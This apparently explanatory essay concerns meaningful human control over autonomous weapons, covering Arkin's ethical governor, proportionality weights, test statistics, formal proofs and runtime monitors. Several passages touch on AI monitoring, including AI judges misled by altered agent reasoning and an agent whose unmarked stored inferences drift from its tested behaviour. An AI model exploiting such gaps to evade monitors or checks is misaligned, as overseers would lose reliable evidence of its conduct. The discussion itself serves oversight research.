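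### Arkin's ethical governor

The most explicit attempt to write down such a rule for a weapon is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which he and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army Research Office. Arkin hypothesized that autonomous systems might eventually fight more humanely than soldiers do. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the governor as software between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the parts that carry them out. It is named after Watt's governor but enforces ethical limits.

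Before the governor considers a strike, a person must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The software then asks four questions:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Would the strike break any prohibition in the laws of war or the rules of engagement?
3. Do the rules of engagement oblige the robot to fire?
4. Is there a weapon and a way of using it that keeps civilian harm proportionate?

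The robot fires only if the answer to the second question is no and the answers to the others are yes. The scheme is unusually cautious because permission to fire isn't enough.

Each prohibition is a short record with a plain description, its legal origin and a logical form. For example, the rule protecting cultural property applies when the statements "target identified" and "target near a cultural landmark" are both true. These statements come from the robot's sensors and mission data, and the governor rechecks them each time the robot proposes an action.

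For the fourth question, the prototype stored hypothetical figures about each weapon. A guided bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a machine gun had a 2 per cent chance and a radius of 1 foot. The software searched for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm relative to the target's importance. It then used a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. The table allowed no collateral damage at the lowest level of necessity, and allowed even "high" collateral damage at the highest.

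Arkin's group tested the governor only in simulation. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The rest of its software ordered an attack, as it did for every identified enemy, but the governor blocked the order because cemeteries counted as cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged the hospital and found one that spared both buildings. It allowed the bombing even though people in the taxi might die, because the table permitted limited harm for a target of that importance.

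Arkin and colleagues also gave the robot a variable they called guilt, while making clear that the robot feels nothing. After each strike, the software compares the damage with what it had predicted and adds

guilt = a(β − θ)

where β is a weighted total of casualties and excess damage, θ is a threshold, and a is a number from 0 to 1 that is lower for more important missions. As guilt accumulates, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. In the simulated example, a bomb that should have harmed no civilians killed two, and a was 0.75. If β − θ were 40, the strike would add 30 points towards a maximum of 100. On a mission important enough for a to be 0.25, the same two deaths would add 10. Arkin and colleagues say plainly that they assigned the weights arbitrarily, to show that the idea could work.

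The simulations showed that software can apply explicit rules of this kind before a weapon fires and record which rule blocked an attack. Both abilities are useful, but the simulated drone was supplied with the information that it was looking at enemy soldiers in a cemetery. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will be able to identify targets accurately in combat, and admit that in most situations this was beyond the technology of the time. The scenarios also didn't compare the governor with human soldiers, so they didn't test Arkin's hypothesis.

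Little military use seems to have followed. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Defense Department would use the architecture. He said that people who hand in such projects get little or no feedback, although the department was still talking to him. In an interview with the robotics website Robohub, he mentioned a version for health care. *Keeping Autonomous Weapons Ethical*, a 2018 note in Issues in Science and Technology, still treated ethical governors as an idea to explore. Meanwhile, armies have adopted software that does a different job, such as Lavender and Maven, which recommend targets to people.

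### Two strikes and no exchange rate

The laws of war forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. They give no figure for "excessive" and leave it to judgment, but Arkin's prototype uses a table to decide it.

Suppose the loitering munition finds two vehicles at once and can attack only one. A troop carrier is on an open road, and an air-defence vehicle is parked beside some houses. Army planners rate the military gain from destroying them at 2 points and 5 points. From past strikes, analysts expect 0.1 civilian deaths if the munition attacks the carrier (one death in ten such strikes) and 0.7 if it attacks the air-defence vehicle. To rank the strikes, the software needs an exchange rate w, the number of points of military gain that one civilian death cancels out:

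score = gain − w × expected deaths

The scores are 2 − 0.1w for the carrier and 5 − 0.7w for the air-defence vehicle, which are equal when w = 5.

| w | Troop carrier | Air-defence vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

If w is 4, the munition should attack the vehicle beside the houses, and if w is 6, it should attack the carrier. If w is 8, the vehicle beside the houses isn't worth attacking even if there is no other target. More accurate sensors or a better damage model could improve the estimates of 0.1 and 0.7, but they wouldn't help anyone find w.

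An engineer might try to work out w from commanders' past decisions. If experienced commanders usually attack when the gain is more than 5 points for each expected civilian death, and usually hold fire otherwise, then 5 fairly describes their practice. But 5 describes only their motivating reasons, and their practice may have been too harsh. The planners' points have the same problem on a smaller scale, because somebody had to decide that an air-defence vehicle was worth two and a half troop carriers.

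Some choices can be made without an exchange rate. A second air-defence vehicle on open ground, with a gain of 5 and 0.1 expected deaths, would be a better target than the one beside the houses whatever the value of w.

### When reasons don't pick out one act

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives grounds for doubting that w has a correct value that nobody has found yet. Kozlovski argues that sometimes the reasons for two options make neither one better, but don't make them equally good either. In the standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone chooses between a career in law and one as a clarinettist.

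The lack of a common unit isn't enough to cause this. Justice has no unit, but people can still say that rejecting immigrants because of their names is less just than using fair quotas. The difficulty is also different from a tie. If the two strikes were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice, such as lowering the expected deaths beside the houses from 0.70 to 0.69. But few commanders who had found the choice hard would find it easy after that change.

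Kozlovski applies this to the tracking condition, which seems to require a system to weigh reasons and act on the result. In one example, an officer must decide how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. A programmer could give every relevant consideration a number and calculate the ideal punishment, but Kozlovski thinks this would be absurd. Several responses may be reasonable, and no calculation will show that one of them is best, even with more data or computing power.

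Kozlovski makes the same complaint about Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of reasons, because it seems to require a number for each reason. This is a little unfair, because their rules use only the order of the reasons. But the order doesn't help with the two strikes either, since the military gain and the civilian deaths both enter through the same law and neither is more distal than the other.

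The mutiny calculation is also less obviously absurd than Kozlovski suggests. Hospitals use points to decide who gets an organ, and many patients would prefer that to leaving it to a doctor's mood. Kozlovski can fairly say that somebody invented the points. Philosophers who think the trouble comes from vague words similarly recommend picking one precise meaning and sticking to it. A ministry could declare that "excessive" means w = 5. The munition would then treat like cases alike, and everyone could see the rule. But w = 4 might have been just as defensible, and it would have sent the munition to the houses.

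Another possibility is to let the commander decide. Ruth Chang, whose work Kozlovski discusses, thinks that when options are "on a par", people can commit to one and thereby give themselves a reason to prefer it. On this view, a commander could commit before launch to giving civilian lives great weight, and the munition could track that commitment. The idea is attractive for choosing a career, where the person who makes the commitment lives with the result. But the people in the houses had no part in making the commander's commitment, and they have to live with it or die because of it.

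Hard constraints avoid some of the weighing. A rule against attacking any vehicle identified as an ambulance applies whatever the target's military value, and it protects people from a commander who is tempted to make exceptions. But if the seeker always gives at least a 1 per cent chance that a vehicle is an ambulance, a ban on attacking possible ambulances would rule out every vehicle, so somebody must choose an acceptable chance. Similarly, a cap of 0.5 expected civilian deaths would rule out the strike beside the houses, but choosing 0.5 instead of 0.8 requires weighing civilian deaths against military gains.

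The software could also refer hard cases to a person. If the ministry can agree only that w lies between 2 and 10, the munition could select a strike by itself when the same strike is best for every value in that range, and otherwise refer the choice to the operator. It would have to refer the case of the carrier and the vehicle beside the houses while still circling, because 8 seconds isn't long enough for a person to think about such a choice. Kozlovski notes that a system that makes no recommendation in cases like this may be of little use if they are common.

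The operator has no extra fact that settles the question, but she can answer for the choice and, as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would want, make it for a reason. Kozlovski shows how a machine's recommendation can undermine this. If the software recommends attacking the carrier "because few civilians are nearby", it hasn't explained why that reason outweighs the greater gain from the other strike. An operator who sees that both options are reasonable also has little reason to object to whichever one the software recommends. It would probably be better to show her the expected gains and deaths for both strikes, without a recommendation.

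Arkin's group also planned for people to make some of the decisions. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) describes software that advises people on their responsibility before a mission, and discusses the consequences of letting operators override the system. An operator who wanted to lift the weapons ban caused by high guilt would have to take responsibility explicitly and accept an outside review. These requirements would make it easier to find out who decided, but wouldn't ensure that the decision was good.

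### A war crime under human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war. She uses it in an unlawful attack anyway and gains the military advantage she wanted. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control. It meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons and to the features of the surroundings that she wants it to respond to. It meets the tracing condition because she understands the weapon and knows that others can blame her for what it does.

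Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good but doesn't guarantee it. On their account, the commander's attack was deliberate, and she is morally and legally culpable for it. If every atrocity counted as a loss of control, she could cite that loss in her defence.

Well-meaning people can also lack meaningful control over a weapon. In another case, the programmers understand the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

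### Whose values, which values and how well specified

People who complain that a weapon has the wrong values may mean different things. Suppose the ministry sets w at 4, and the munition destroys the air-defence vehicle beside the houses and kills a child.

The child's parents might object that nobody asked them. They live under the munition but can't vote in the country that launched it, so the munition's values are those of a foreign ministry. The laws of war partly remedy this, because states agree to them without knowing whose villages will be at risk, but those laws don't determine w. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves open whose reasons are relevant.

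An army chaplain might accept that the ministry was entitled to decide but think it decided badly, because a child's life shouldn't be exchanged for any number of vehicles. The decision is also what is wrong in the case of the unlawful commander, since she knows what she wants and the weapon does it.

An engineer might find that the software gives 5 points for any air-defence vehicle, even a burnt-out one. The ministry never wanted to risk lives to hit a wreck. As in Wiener's war game, the scoring rule is bad, although here the right people are in charge. The ministry can find such mistakes by running the rule on many imagined cases and checking whether it still endorses the results. It can then change the points, but the corrected munition will still use a w of 4, and the parents and the chaplain will have as much reason to object as before.

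## What tests can show about untried situations and about the people responsible

A ministry that runs its scoring rule on a thousand imagined cases learns what the rule does in those cases, but the munition will be used in others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant moral reasons. Responsiveness depends on what the system would do if things were different, for example if the troop carrier below were an ambulance. A test team can park an ambulance on a range and observe what the munition does that day, but the team then needs an argument for applying that result to ambulances it didn't test.

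### Three hundred clean trials

Statistics supplies one such argument. Suppose the team stages 300 dives, drawn at random from the situations the munition will meet, and the munition attacks no wrong targets. If it fails in a proportion p of dives, and the dives are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, that is about 4.9 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is the p that solves

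(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n, or 1 per cent for 300 trials. (This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 1 per cent. To calculate that chance, someone would have to say how likely the various rates were before the test.)

Over 2,000 engagements, a 1 per cent failure rate means 20 expected failures. The true rate may be much lower. If it is 0.1 per cent, the army should expect 2 failures, and the test had a 74 per cent chance of a clean run. The test can't show which rate is the true one. The team would need about 6,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one expected failure in 2,000 engagements. If one of the original 300 trials had failed, the bound would be about 1.6 per cent.

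The trials also have to be independent. If the team films 30 scenes and runs each one ten times, and the seeker always treats the same scene the same way, the team has only 30 independent trials. The bound is then 9.5 per cent, which allows up to 190 expected failures in 2,000 engagements.

A low failure rate can also hide a complete failure to track a morally relevant difference. Suppose one dive in 500 is at an armoured ambulance, and the seeker attacks every ambulance. Its failure rate is 0.2 per cent, and a random sample of 300 dives has a 55 per cent chance of including no armoured ambulances. The munition may well pass the test, although it doesn't distinguish armoured ambulances from troop carriers. The tracking condition concerns each morally relevant difference, so the team would need to stage 300 dives at armoured ambulances, another 300 at vehicles with children nearby, and so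 on. Ten yes-or-no features can occur in 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination 300 times would take more than 300,000 dives.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the ways testers can save work. One is to test a single representative from each class of inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour. Another is to cover only combinations of a few features at a time. Six well-chosen scenes can cover all four yes-or-no combinations for every pair of the ten features, but they may miss a failure that needs three features together, such as an ambulance in dust at dusk.

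Testers may group cases into the wrong classes. In an example from Richard and colleagues, planning software proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both changes reassign a unit, so a tester who puts them in the same class and samples one case may never examine the dangerous one. To separate them, the tester must already know why the difference matters.

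### When the bound lapses

The 1 per cent bound applies to one version of the munition, in the mix of situations from which the team drew its trials. An enemy can change that mix. Suppose one paint pattern in 1,000 makes the seeker mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Random trials will probably miss the pattern, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every bus in the district. The same seeker will then mistake nearly every bus it sees for a troop carrier.

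The setting can change even if the enemy does nothing. If the army tested the munition mostly over farmland and now wants to use it in towns, the team can analyse the town trials separately. But if only 50 of the 300 trials took place in towns, the bound for towns is about 6 per cent.

After a software update, the 300 trials are results for a seeker that the army no longer uses. The team can repeat them, but if the engineers tuned the update on recordings of those trials, a second clean run is weak evidence, because the new seeker may work well only on those scenes. The team needs to test it on scenes that the engineers haven't seen.

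Armies usually handle updates by retesting after a declared change. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. Their paper is about agentic AI, which pursues goals over many steps, uses tools and often keeps a memory. The munition's seeker is much simpler, but an army might use agentic software to choose the munition's search area. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing.

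Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agentic system maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences along with the sightings, and the officer who takes over can't tell them apart. The stored information affects how the system acts, so it may no longer behave as it did in the tests. But the software version is the same, so nothing prompts a retest.

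Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. They think the argument is the weak part for agentic systems. Even an accurate report from testers who followed every rule may not give good reason to expect the same behavior in the field. They conclude that the documented record can't support broad claims about such systems, though narrower ones may be possible if the methods mature.

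### Proofs, simulators and monitors

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many untried cases. Suppose the munition starts its dive on its line and follows the rule u = −(p + 2v), where p is now its sideways position again. Let d(k) be the distance a gust pushes it sideways during second k. Each gust affects the position for two seconds, after which the rule has cancelled it, so

p(k) = d(k−1) + d(k−2)

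If no gust pushes the munition more than 3 m in a second, the munition is never more than 6 m off its line, whatever order the gusts come in. No number of test dives could prove this for every order.

But this proof doesn't account for the limits of the fins. The rule calls for a change in velocity of d(k−2) − d(k−1). If gusts of 3 m come from opposite sides in successive seconds, this is 6 m/s, but the fins can provide only 5 m/s. If the engineer assumes gusts of at most 2.5 m, the proof also holds for the real fins, and the munition stays within 5 m of its line. She also has to assume that the autopilot's value for velocity is exact. That is doubtful if the autopilot calculates velocity from camera readings, because the calculation may treat a gust as the munition's own drift.

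Formal verification proves that a model has a stated property. Someone must still check that the model fits the munition, and the property must be one that an engineer can state mathematically. Nobody has a mathematical definition of an ambulance in terms of pixels, so nobody can state the theorem that the seeker always recognises one. Richard and colleagues recommend formal methods for limits on what a system may do, because a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague to verify.

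Simulation needs no such definition and costs little. A team that runs 300,000 simulated dives without a failure gets an upper bound of 0.001 per cent on the failure rate, but only in the simulated world. If real dust hides red crosses and simulated dust doesn't, the bound doesn't apply to dusty days. The team can check the simulator by staging some of the same dives on a range, but that again gives it only a few hundred real trials.

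In stress testing, testers deliberately try to make the seeker fail, for example by putting mud on an ambulance's roof. One such failure disproves a claim that the seeker never attacks ambulances. If the testers find no failures, they have shown only that they couldn't make the seeker fail. They also can't use the number of failures to estimate how often the munition will fail in ordinary use. Stress testing deals with an adaptable enemy better than random trials do, provided the testers are about as inventive as the enemy and know as much about the seeker.

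Simulation and stress testing can produce more runs than people have time to watch, so testers may want software to grade them. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark of AI models that judge agents' behaviour, in which none of the models did well on every type of task. In another study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same increased the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to sort results but not to certify a system. Software can easily record that the munition hit an ambulance, but to decide whether a strike caused excessive harm, it would need something like the exchange rate w.

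Engineers can add a monitor that takes over when something goes wrong, so that they don't have to predict everything the seeker will do. For the munition, this could be a small program that checks position and time, and hands over to a simple controller whose only task is to turn the munition away. Engineers could then prove that the munition never attacks outside its box or after its 30 minutes, whatever the seeker does. They would have to assume that the monitor's position and clock are right, that the handover comes at least 1.5 seconds before impact, and that the simple controller works from every state in which it might take over.

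The proof is valuable because it doesn't require anyone to understand the seeker. But an enemy can make the first assumption false by faking the satellite navigation signal. And a monitor that protects ambulances would need to recognise them, which is the problem the engineers were trying to avoid. Richard and colleagues describe similar checks for AI agents, in which software blocks a forbidden action before the agent takes it. They also describe "contracts" under which an agent obeys a rule with at least a stated probability, though testers would presumably need trials to estimate that probability.

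The army can also narrow the conditions of use, as Cummings's certificates would. If the team spreads its 300 trials evenly over ten combinations of terrain and weather, each gets only 30 and the bound for each is 9.5 per cent. If it runs all 300 on open ground in daylight, the bound there is 1 per cent, but the army has no evidence about other conditions and shouldn't use the munition in them. Restricting use in this way assumes that the conditions will last until impact and that the commander can tell whether they hold. Richard and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe the conditions of military command in advance as neatly as carmakers describe roads and weather, partly because an enemy is trying to change the conditions.

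They suggest that each remaining uncertainty have a named person responsible for it and a date or event at which the evidence expires. The army would have to keep deciding whether the system was still fit for use. But naming someone doesn't ensure that she understands what she is responsible for.

### The programmer and the commander

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but commanders overrate it. The weapon fails the tracing condition because no single person both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. An army could easily overlook this failure.

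Suppose a programmer knows that a munition's seeker detects hot engines, so the munition may attack a bus that has just stopped. She describes the problem in an annex to the manual. The commander who signs for the munition thinks the seeker recognises vehicles by their shape. An auditor checking whether the army has documented the munition's limits will find the annex, and one checking whether an officer has accepted responsibility will find the signature. The munition would pass both audits and could still hit the bus because of a fault the commander did not know about.

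The auditor should therefore ask both questions about the same person. Even then, the condition requires only that the commander understand the weapon or be "in the position to understand" it. If the annex is one clear page and she had a week to read it, she probably was in that position. If the warning is on page 900, in notation she never learned, and she had ten minutes before launch, she probably wasn't. Counting the pages and minutes isn't enough to decide this, because someone still has to judge how much the army can fairly expect of her.

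### Examining the commander

An examiner can test a commander's knowledge of the munition's limits by showing her recorded scenes and asking what it will do in each. Her score can depend heavily on how often the munition fails in the chosen scenes. If it behaves correctly in 95 out of 100 ordinary scenes, a commander who always predicts success will score 95 per cent without knowing any of its limits. The same commander will score only 50 per cent if the munition fails in half the scenes.

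The commander may also be right for the wrong reason. Devitt gives the example of a soldier who takes someone for a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is helping him. The man is a civilian, but the charity also treats fighters, so the soldier is right by luck. Similarly, the commander might correctly predict that the munition will spare a parked ambulance because she thinks the seeker recognises the red cross, when the munition spares it because its engine is cold. The examiner should also show her an ambulance with its engine running.

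The examination is also only a sample, because it tests a rested commander in a classroom on one version of the software. After an update, some of what she learned may no longer be true, even if the new munition is better. Richard and colleagues make the related point that an operator's reliance on a system can be judged well only if somebody has established how well the system performs. They leave how to test human supervision to later research.

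Authority is easier to check. An inspector can read the orders to see whether the commander may cancel a mission. The commander can then cancel one in an exercise while the inspector watches whether the munition turns away and whether a superior officer overrules her. But people don't always use the control they have. George and colleagues point out that a system's design can discourage people from using it, and see this as a threat to the tracing condition.

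Richard and colleagues suggest looking for this by recording how often operators reject the system's recommendations and why. The approval rate alone is hard to interpret, because it rises both when the system improves and when operators approve recommendations out of habit.

It is much harder to test whether the commander understands that others may hold her to account, because she can learn the right answer for the examination. An examiner would learn more by giving her a mission slightly outside the tested conditions and seeing whether she refuses it or at least asks questions. But she might behave differently in a war, with a general pressing her to act. The tracing condition also concerns whether other people's moral reactions to her would be legitimate, and no examination of her can establish that. If the munition destroys a bus and the villagers are angry with her, people have to settle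 by moral argument whether she deserves their anger.

### What people feel responsible for

Researchers can at least ask people how responsible they feel. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, studied seven health professionals in a simulated pandemic. In each round, they had to send 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, and there were too few beds. After a round alone, they worked with a computer program in three ways, always in the same order:

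1. The program gave advice, and the participant made every decision.
2. The program left the morally difficult patients to the participant and dealt with the others itself, though the participant could change this division.
3. The program made every decision while the participant watched.

Before the second arrangement, participants answered four questions about whether a patient's age, profession, sex or family situation should affect priority. Each preference raised or lowered a patient's score by a quarter of a point, while symptom severity counted for 1 to 3 points. The program also used these answers in the third arrangement, so the participants had set some of its values in advance, much as a ministry might.

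Participants rated how responsible they felt for the patients on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.58 when the program advised them and 4.16 when they shared the work with it, and were lowest when it decided everything. None felt that answering the questions had given them control, although some noticed that the program was following their answers. Similarly, a commander who sets a munition's limits before launch might not feel that its later actions are hers, even if she knows the army will hold her responsible for them.

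Participants in the experiment also made a small version of the commander's mistake. The program's advice came from the answers of ten people who weren't experts, but participants took it to represent what doctors in general would do, and many changed their decisions when it disagreed with them. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. Participants under time pressure seldom read the program's explanations, although they said afterwards that the explanations were useful.

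Seven people are too few to show much, and a technical fault kept one of them out of the second arrangement. The order was fixed, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Van der Waa and colleagues used the ratings mainly to start interviews. They propose measuring meaningful human control by how much control people feel they have, whether the team follows ethical guidelines, and whether its behaviour fits people's moral values. A team could do well on all three measures even if nobody in it could predict when the program would fail.

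In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. The adviser first recommended the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answers. The proportion who changed was almost the same for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended the fewest civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answers.

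No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because someone asked them again. But if a commander's judgment changes this easily, a munition that tracks her reasons at launch may be tracking the last recommendation she read. An examiner who records her moral views also can't assume she will still hold them a month later.

A feeling of control can be misleading too. Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's own actions the sense of agency. They measure it with questionnaires, or indirectly through effects that tend to vary with it. Tiebosch's master's thesis, *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), discusses experiments in which people felt more in control when a computer helped them do better, even though they had less direct control. Tiebosch sees this as support for the tracking condition, because people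 seem to feel in control when the results match their intentions.

The same finding is a reason not to use the feeling of control as a test of tracing. A commander may feel fully in control of a munition that has always hit what she wanted, without knowing what would make it hit something else. Tiebosch similarly argues that a toddler wouldn't have meaningful control of an advanced targeting system, however closely the system followed her intentions.

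Measuring how responsible people feel and what they know about the AI in the same experiment would be useful. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. Researchers could also ask the cadets to predict what the AI will do next, and see whether those who feel most responsible are also the ones who can predict its mistakes. With a programmer and a commander, the person who feels most responsible and the person who can predict the mistakes are different people.

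*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with robot swarms in emergencies, objects that accounts such as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's expect too much of people, because they assume someone who can always intervene knowingly and deliberately. It would instead ask whether an organisation helps its members to recognise reasons, respond to them within their roles, and answer for what they do, with feedback over time. The objection is partly unfair, since someone who understood the system beforehand and never intervenes can meet the tracing condition.

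The proposal suggests things an auditor could check over several months, such as whether munition crews report near misses and whether anyone changes the training as a result. It might also help with the case of the programmer and the commander. A programmer who has to attend the inquiry into a destroyed bus will find it harder to think that the munition's use is none of her business. A commander who has read the findings of earlier inquiries is less likely to believe that the seeker recognises shapes.
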